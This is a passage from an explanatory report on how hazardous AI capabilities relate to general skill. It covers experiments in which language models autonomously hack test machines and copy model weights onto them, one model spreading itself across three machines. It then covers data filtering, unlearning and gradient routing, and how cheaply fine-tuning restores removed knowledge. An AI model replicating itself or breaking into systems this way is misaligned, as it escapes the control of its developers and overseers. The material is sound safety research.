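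### A chain of steps

Even if every component follows general capability, the complete task may be hard to predict. As with complete exploits, the success rates of the separate steps multiply. Suppose that replication takes six independent steps:

| Success rate at each step | Average per step | All six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 90% | 53% |
| 98% at every step | 98% | 89% |
| 85% at every step | 85% | 38% |
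| 98% at five steps, 20% at one | 85% | 18% |

An improvement from 90% to 98% per step raises the overall success rate by 36 percentage points. The overall rate would still track the general score if that score predicted the step rates exactly. But near 90%, a one-point error in the predicted step rate becomes an error of about 3.5 points in the predicted overall rate.

Uneven skills are a bigger problem. The last two models in the table have the same average, but one completes the chain twice as often as the other. The AI Security Institute's 60% is an average of this kind, so it can't be converted into a chance of replicating from start to finish.

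The calculation underestimates the chance of success if a model can recover from failure. With one retry at each step, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing all six steps rises from 53% to 94%. Noticing and correcting mistakes is a general agentic skill, which supports the view that dangerous capabilities track general capability. On a real network, though, a failed step might alert the defenders and leave no chance to retry.

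### Complete replications in 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They had each model break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a language model onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead.

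| Model | Release | Complete replications (refusals excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The rate of complete replications rose fivefold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, far more than the change in their general skill would suggest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives their time horizons as about 5 and 12 hours, though the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This increase in the point estimate is a little more than one doubling, or six or seven ECI points by Epoch AI's rule.

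The results for each step explain most of the jump. Opus 4.5 took control of the target and found the model's files in all 37 runs. It copied the weights in 32 and started the copy in 26, but got an answer from the copy in only 6. Its average success rate across the eight steps that Air and colleagues tracked was 86%. If it had completed the last step as often as Opus 4.6 did, it would have completed about 60% of its runs instead of 16%. Opus 4's weak point was copying the weights, which it did in only 8 of the 35 runs in which it found them. A general score might show that a model is improving, but it wouldn't identify which step is holding the model back or predict when that step will stop being a problem.

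Differences between companies are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out a month apart, yet the gap between their success rates is more than four times its standard error. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor, matched GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model, by succeeding in 16 of 48 runs. If general capability decided the outcome, GPT-5.4 should have beaten it.

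Elicitation differed in both comparisons, however. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and reluctance may have affected the others. The Qwen models used different supporting software and handed the second half of the job to a fresh agent, which kept the first from running out of working memory. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after that handover to full memory or interrupted transfers rather than to a lack of skill. These results are a reason to expect sizable residuals, but they don't measure how much of a residual comes from the model itself.

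In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It started from a single prompt, and each new copy carried out the next attack. This shows that the whole process can work without human help, but not how often it would succeed.

None of these figures estimates success in the real world. The targets had one simple flaw each and no defenses, and the researchers told the model where to find them. Every model broke in at a high rate, so the experiment reveals little about models whose weak point is hacking. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable machines with powerful enough hardware.

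The experiment came after Anthropic and OpenAI had both reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then made it a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. The sudden rise between two neighboring Claude models makes it risky to assume that replication tracks general agentic skill closely enough to be measured less often.

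### What filtering or unlearning could remove

A developer could remove discussions of AI systems escaping control, or specialized material on breaking into computers and avoiding detection, from a model's training data. It couldn't remove the other material relevant to autonomous replication without making the model much less useful, because the same knowledge lets a model manage servers and deploy software for customers.

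Because replication depends on every step in the chain, removing one necessary skill might be enough to make most attempts fail. In the six-step example, lowering a single step from 98% to 20% cuts the overall success rate from 89% to 18%, even with the other five unchanged. This works only if the model has no way around the missing step. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, models decided on their own to download the weights from a public source instead of copying them from the first machine. An agent with internet access might also look up whatever its developer left out of its training. Anyone can already download an open-weight model's weights, so obtaining them doesn't require getting past its developer's defenses.

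Evidence on removing dangerous capabilities mostly concerns other domains. The AI Security Institute mentions early signs that leaving certain harmful data out of training can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving benign ones, but it doesn't report a test on replication. WMDP, the benchmark usually used to measure the removal of hazardous knowledge, has no section on replication. Anthropic's attempt to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills is relevant to the break-in step, but even if it succeeded, the model could still copy files, start servers and keep them running.

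## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology comes from a recognizable body of text, so a developer can try to remove that text before training, a method called pretraining data filtering. In the first section's invented example, rebuilding model D without hazardous material eliminated most of its hazard score but barely lowered its general score. Several research groups have built real models this way.

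### The steps of a filter

1. **Define the domain.** Researchers choose a forget domain, which the model should not learn, and a retain domain, which it should. They also choose tests for each.
2. **Label the data.** A program scores every document, or every token (a word or part of a word), for how closely it relates to the forget domain.
3. **Remove or mask.** The researchers discard the flagged documents, or block the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens. They usually add other text to keep the total amount the same.
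4. **Train.** The model learns from scratch on what remains.
5. **Compare.** The researchers train an unfiltered twin, with the same design and the same amount of text, and give both models the same tests.

Labeling involves a trade-off. A lenient filter misses hazardous passages, while a strict one also discards harmless material on neighboring subjects.

The twin makes this stronger evidence than a correlation. Data on existing models can't show how much of the link between hazard scores and general scores comes from general capability and how much from the extra hazardous text that models with bigger budgets train on. A filtered model and its twin differ only in their training text, so if the filtered model scores lower on hazards but not on general capability, the missing text caused the difference. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic built without deliberate cyber training, has no twin, so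 its comparison with Mythos 5 was hard to interpret.

The comparison is imperfect because the replacement text can have effects of its own. Training is also expensive, so researchers often train only one model per setting, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, each on 550 billion tokens. Most of the team worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute.

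Their filter had two stages. For the first, a language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a small model that classified the whole text by its meaning. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two of the terms and skipped the second stage, so running this model took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

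The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. A weaker version ran the classifier on the documents flagged in the final phase. The classifier labeled almost half of them harmless, which reduced the share of documents removed from that phase to 5%.

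A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered twin only until it reached about 50%. The twin would have looked barely more knowledgeable than that program on the original test, so they made two harder versions. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without seeing the alternatives.

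The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version of the test that didn't show answer choices. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the matching model trained on unfiltered data. Their scores on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology did not fall overall. At least in this experiment, most of the measured hazardous knowledge could be removed without lowering general performance.

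O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the models' scores could improve but stayed well below the twin's. Less than a tenth as much fine-tuning defeated safeguards that were added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' hazard scores.

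The slow recovery is evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than having it but not showing it. A little further training usually brings back hidden knowledge, whereas a model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the new text.

O'Brien and colleagues tried and failed to strengthen the filter by having Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and adding the results to the training data. Fine-tuning on the rewritten documents often raised the filtered models' scores, though false statements shouldn't teach correct answers. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the questions, which would mean that even the improved tests partly measure something other than knowledge.

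### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, then trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

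| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WMDP questions | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Margin above guessing (25%) | 8.7 points | 5.8 points |

Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the gap between the score and random guessing shrank by a third. Accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, but that is about seven times the margin of error on either score, so the drop is unlikely to be noise. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. Mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

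The effect may have been small because the unfiltered model, which scored only 33.7%, had little hazardous knowledge to remove. The breadth of the filter probably mattered too. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much, while Anthropic chose a threshold that didn't lower scores on its harmless tests. Anthropic didn't publish the model's size or the share of text it removed, so outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more.

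Anthropic also found that a filter's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its best classifier on artificial test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a developer can't certify a filter by testing it on sample documents and has to train a model on the filtered data and test that model's hazardous knowledge.

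### Filtering single tokens

Discarding whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are hazardous, but leaving those sentences in can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training pages.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead. They wanted the models to keep other knowledge, including the closely related field of biology.

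To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into interpretable features, and picked out about 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

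Rathi and Radford tried both masking and removing the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads a medical phrase but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces the phrase, so the model doesn't see it.

They measured how badly the filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For the largest model, token removal gave a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning an unfiltered model could match it with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

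The slowdown makes the difference in performance sound bigger than it is, because loss (the error in predicting text) falls slowly as compute rises. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 56% higher than the twin's, and a 30-fold slowdown means one about 19% higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. The largest model took only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, if compute grows with the square of model size, as it does under the training recipe used.

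On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. When they answered health questions in their own words, token filtering cut the correctness of their answers at least tenfold. One model called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in non-science subjects and in sciences other than biology and medicine held up.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical test independently with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. They measured how much filtering raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. These are the results for their largest models:

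| Increase in loss compared with the unfiltered twin | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Other subjects | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The token filter did more than twice as much damage to medicine, but it damaged biology in about the same proportion. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering harms biology less when both filters do equal damage to medicine, but it shows that a more precise filter can still harm a neighboring subject. Both filters left distant subjects nearly unchanged.

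### Protein models

Specialized biological models are smaller than leading language models, and their training data comes with labels. A protein database records which proteins come from viruses, so developers can filter those out without a classifier.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used this to run an unusually clean test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2-type models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as a language model predicts missing words. Some were trained on the full database and others on versions with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

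On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats (the standard unit of loss) at any model size, which means the model assigned the correct answer at most about 0.8% more or less probability. On viral proteins, the broadest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, which means it assigned the correct answer about 15% less probability.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how mutations affect a protein, by comparing each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. For models with 3 billion parameters, excluding viral proteins from the training data lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 on 31 viral datasets but barely changed it on 186 non-viral datasets.

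Retroviruses, the viral family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. On the mutation test, the correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.342 over six datasets, enough to explain just over half of the average drop. The correlation for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018.

Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses. The 0.124 drop in viral performance therefore shouldn't be read as a uniform loss across viruses. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins in general, so filtering might have a broader effect on a model that is better with viruses. Maiwald and colleagues caution that none of their scores measure the ability to cause harm.

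Developers have already released models with exclusions like these. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting viral mutations and did little harm elsewhere.

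The evidence on Evo 2 is less encouraging. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that Evo 2's predictions for mutations in human viruses had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory results, close to useless. After 29 hours of fine-tuning on one H100, a high-end AI chip, the correlation rose to 0.164, near that of an unfiltered ESM-2 model. They also extracted useful predictions from the original model's internal activity without fine-tuning, so the low score was partly due to poor elicitation.

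Even so, fine-tuning improved Evo 2 quickly on species closely related to those in the new data, but much less, or not at all, on more distant ones. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that narrow filters mostly affected the families they removed. A filter therefore has to cover the target's close relatives too, but data on more distant species teaches the model much less about the target, if anything.

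### Why the effect grows with scale

One might expect bigger models to overcome a filter, since they learn more from each example. So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened with size, mainly because the unfiltered twin improves faster. The protein models show this clearly:

| Gain in rank correlation from 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
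| Viral mutations | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral mutations | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered model got 99% of the benefit of scale on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. A larger model's extra capacity helps little with viruses when its training data has so little about them. The 36% presumably came from patterns that all proteins share.

The same mechanism explains why Rathi and Radford's slowdown grows. Let C be training compute. On the forget domain, suppose that the unfiltered model's loss is kC^(−α) and the filtered model's is mC^(−β), where β is smaller than α because the filtered model improves more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

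slowdown = (m/k)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

When β is less than α, the exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown rises with compute. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown about six times larger.

This supports separability, but it also means the size of the effect depends heavily on the unfiltered twin. A filtered model can keep getting better at the hazardous subject while the reported effect of the filter grows. The filtered model's own score is the better measure of whether it has reached a fixed level of danger.

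### Why recovery is still cheap

The cost of restoring the missing knowledge is small next to the cost of the original training:

| Filtered model | Original training tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.06% | Still below the twin |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 315 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% | Matched the twin |
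| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters, document filter | About 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Matched the twin on medical articles |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters, token filter | About 21 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% | Matched the twin on medical articles |

The filtered model already has most of what the hazardous capability requires. A language model can process scientific prose and has learned neighboring subjects, and a protein model has learned what proteins in general look like. Fine-tuning only has to add the missing part, so it takes less compute than the original training, which had to teach everything.

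The medical figures are very low, since 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel. But they probably overstate how easily medical *knowledge* comes back. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models on medical research articles and tested them on others, so some of the early improvement may have come from learning how these articles are written. At the largest model size, recovery took about twenty times as much fine-tuning with their own method, which suppresses medical knowledge during training, as with document filtering.

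Maiwald and colleagues estimate that full recovery for the 3-billion-parameter protein model takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and costs $47 to $79. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. That estimate may be a little low, because it covers only the cost of a fine-tuning run that left the filtered models still trailing the twin.

The cost may not stay this low. In the protein models, it rose roughly fiftyfold between 150 million and 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost around $30,000, which might deter an individual but not a well-funded group. But in the medical experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering was about the same at every model size. Each token takes more compute to process in a bigger model, so the cost still rose, but more slowly.

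These figures leave out the cost of finding the data. That cost hardly matters for proteins, because the sequences are in public databases, but it may matter for text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, based on what WMDP cost to create, that assembling good fine-tuning material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need experts. Hazardous material should be harder to collect than the harmless proxy they used. If they are right, data filtering is a bigger obstacle for novices, who can't recognize good material, than for people who already know the field.

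### What a filter leaves in place

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An agent that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developer removed.

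O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is weaker for long tasks, where a model could also help choose among sources and combine them. Their test shows that filtered models can still read about the subject, but it doesn't show whether they can use what they read in a difficult project, because the abstract made each question trivial even for a non-expert.

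Filtering also removes useful science. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters made models worse across the board. In both medical studies, filtering weakened the models' biology, which suggests that a vaccine researcher might lose useful help. Anthropic has acknowledged that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. To work around this, a developer could release a filtered model to the public and give vetted users a version with the missing material trained back in. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models would have different knowledge.

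A reader of O'Brien's post objected that a model that is good at reasoning might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and physics, and that the only sure way to stop it would be to damage its general ability. There is some evidence that allowed data can partly make up for missing data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained between them.

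The widening gap counts against this objection at the sizes tested so far, but the trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

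None of these experiments removed the general skills that turn knowledge into results. In the protein-design project, Opus 5 seemed to fall short of Mythos 5 in judgment rather than in biology, and a filter aimed at virology papers wouldn't affect judgment. Programming skill poses the same problem for cyber offense and autonomous replication. O'Brien hopes to test whether a filter can remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering, and notes that filtering out biology knowledge had also looked difficult beforehand.

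Filtering seems less suited to changing a model's behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

Scale is probably the biggest gap in the evidence. Llama-3's largest version has almost 60 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, which had also learned less than other models of their size. Labeling is also a practical difficulty. Rathi and Radford relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

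Filtering is already used on larger models, but without published comparisons to unfiltered versions. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet in the earlier comparison with Code World Model, gpt-oss-120b scored level with Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP biology. OpenAI may have targeted more sensitive material than WMDP covers, or the scores may be too close to the test's ceiling to show a difference. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data could help settle this, but OpenAI hasn't released one. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies could afford such experiments but reveal very little about their training data.

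## Removing hazardous knowledge after or during training

A developer who filters training data must decide what to remove before training starts, and must retrain the model to change that decision. Unlearning takes less compute because it alters a finished model. The first results, in 2024, suggested that it could erase hazardous knowledge and leave everything else intact, but later tests recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. Newer methods act during training. Some confine knowledge of a hazardous subject to parameters that the developer can delete afterwards, and one repeatedly pushes the model away from the subject as it learns.

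### How RMU works

As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use to predict the next token. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, retrains some of the lower layers so that hazardous text produces useless activations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the quantity that this training minimizes:

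loss = average over forget text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

- **t** is a token, and the double bars with a square mean squared distance.
- **M(t)** is the list of activations that the model produces for that token while researchers are altering it.
- **M₀(t)** is the list that an untouched copy of the original model produces.
- **u** is a random direction of length 1, which stays the same throughout. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes drawing each of its entries from between 0 and 1.
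- **c** sets how far along that direction the activations should move.
- **α** sets how much weight the second part of the loss receives.

The first part is smallest when all hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations, which give the later layers no useful information. The second part is smallest when the model processes harmless text exactly as it did before. If α is zero, nothing protects the model's other abilities, and if α is very large, the model hardly changes.

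An early version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations along an "unlearning direction." Li and colleagues reported that it cut accuracy on WMDP to about 25%, equivalent to random guessing, and left accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU nearly unchanged. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, also failed to extract the missing knowledge. Taken at face value, these results mean the treated model had a very large negative residual, as one would expect if hazardous knowledge were fully separable from general capability.

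Li and colleagues had in mind models that companies keep on their own servers. A company could offer the unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Making the knowledge hard to reach might be enough in that setting, but not for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it.

### Removed or only hidden

There were early signs that RMU hides knowledge rather than removing it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes the method as very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the model distorts its activations for every token that follows, which can leave the underlying knowledge intact.

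Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that people using hand-written prompts jailbroke RMU models that had withstood many automated attacks.

Deeb and Roger wanted a test to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Retraining the model on the forgotten subject and measuring how quickly it recovers is not enough, because the model may have learned the subject again, and nobody knows in advance how fast a model without that knowledge would learn it.

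They solved this by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. For example, knowing when one event happened in the twentieth century doesn't help anyone date an unrelated event. The test then has four steps:

1. Make a model unlearn a whole set of such facts.
2. Split the set at random into five parts of 157 questions.
3. Retrain the model on four of the parts.
4. Ask it about the fifth.

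The retraining data contains no information about the fifth part, so correct answers about it must come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning. Retraining on some of the facts restores the rest because unlearning hid them all in the same way.

The standard for removal is strict, since the model's weights must share zero mutual information with the removed fact. Deeb and Roger give the example of the World Health Organization's founding in 1948. If a method had fully removed this fact, the weights would be no different if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead.

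They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The fact sets included historical dates, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept general accuracy within 5% of its original level. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, and the margin above guessing would still be about four fifths of the original.

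Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because they had to protect general performance. They applied RMU so strongly that general accuracy fell to 25% and the model became useless, but retraining still recovered most of the dates it had been trained to forget.

The main concern with the test is that retraining might teach the model something about the held-out questions. To check this, Deeb and Roger paired invented names with random birth years, which have no pattern to learn. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31% after retraining on four parts of the set, not far above guessing. The WMDP questions are harder to separate from one another, so the historical dates and birthdays give clearer evidence than the hazardous material does.

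The birthdays were also an exception for two of the three methods, with less than 35% coming back. The researchers had to teach the model the birthdays by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them, and knowledge added late may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. A researcher who tests unlearning only on freshly taught facts could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on hazardous knowledge.

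Retraining a model on some of the removed facts can prove that it still holds the others, but failing to recover them doesn't prove they are gone, because the removal method may have hidden each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide programming into parts that reveal nothing about one another, so the test provides little evidence about cyber offense or autonomous replication.

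Later comparisons with filtering are consistent with Deeb and Roger's results. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning ten times better than models treated with a leading unlearning method. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, it raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge by only 34% to 47%, and the benefit didn't grow with model size.

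### Reserving parameters for a hazardous subject

Training uses gradients to change a model's parameters. After each batch of text, a computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, then nudges each one in the direction that reduces the error. Knowledge about any subject therefore ends up spread through the whole network.

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, blocks some parameter updates during training depending on what the text is about. Text on a hazardous subject mainly changes a small reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training.

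Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its biology. The reserved part was tiny, with one of the 32 attention heads in each block and 64 of the 4,096 units in its other main component. Each kind of text received different treatment:

| Text | While the model reads | While it learns |
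|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All parameters are active | Only the reserved parameters change |
| Confidently labeled as something else | The reserved parameters are off | Only the other parameters change |
| Everything else | All parameters are active | All parameters can change |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the reserved part, so that deleting it later does little damage.

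Shilov and colleagues compared selective gradient masking with two filtered models. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighboring sciences than the broad filter did, but it made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient.

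The removal also held up much better than unlearning:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to match the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The Wikipedia collection contained about 137 million biology tokens. Restoring the filtered and masked models took well over half that amount, while restoring the RMU model took about a tenth of it. Part of the masked model's resistance may be due to slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general performance, its advantage over the narrow filter disappeared later in fine-tuning.

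More surprisingly, the method also worked on text that the labels missed. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish ability. They deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second number to the first leakage, and here it was 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100%, because a model learns normally from anything the filter misses.

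The likely reason is that the reserved parameters soon become the part of the network that handles Spanish best. Unlabeled Spanish text then activates and changes them most, even though nothing restricts its updates to them. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues confirmed that unlabeled Spanish changed mainly the reserved parameters.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this continued, filtering would work with less accurate labels in larger models, which would remove one of its main practical difficulties. But these are very small models, and the leakage figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to certain words, so that it seems to know less than it does. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not when they measured leakage.

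### Several models from one training run

The developer can delete the reserved parameters from a copy of the model and keep the original, so one training run yields a version with the hazardous ability and a version without it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. During training, text on virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared core. The company switches that module off for users who shouldn't have access to virology knowledge.

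They measured performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. In a first test, the subjects were topics in children's stories:

| Method | Topics to keep | Topics to remove | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
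| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it is meant to forget, but a small amount of fine-tuning undid almost all of its effect. GRAM behaved like filtering throughout, though it required training only one model instead of five.

Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again nearly matched filtering on all four. Each module can be turned on or off independently, so one training run gives 16 possible models.

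When the researchers hid half of the labels, the two methods' results diverged. The removed subjects had a compute ratio of 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. This further supports absorption, in larger models and on more realistic text, though the evidence isn't fully independent because Cloud and another researcher worked on both studies.

The trend with model size also matched what Rathi and Radford found for filtering. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between the ordinary model and the filtered one widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. GRAM closely matched filtering at every size, though Roland and colleagues were able to do only one run per setting above 800 million parameters.

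Their explanation is that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already mastered this, so more of its improvement on virology papers comes from learning virology. A model that never trained on those papers can't get that part of the improvement.

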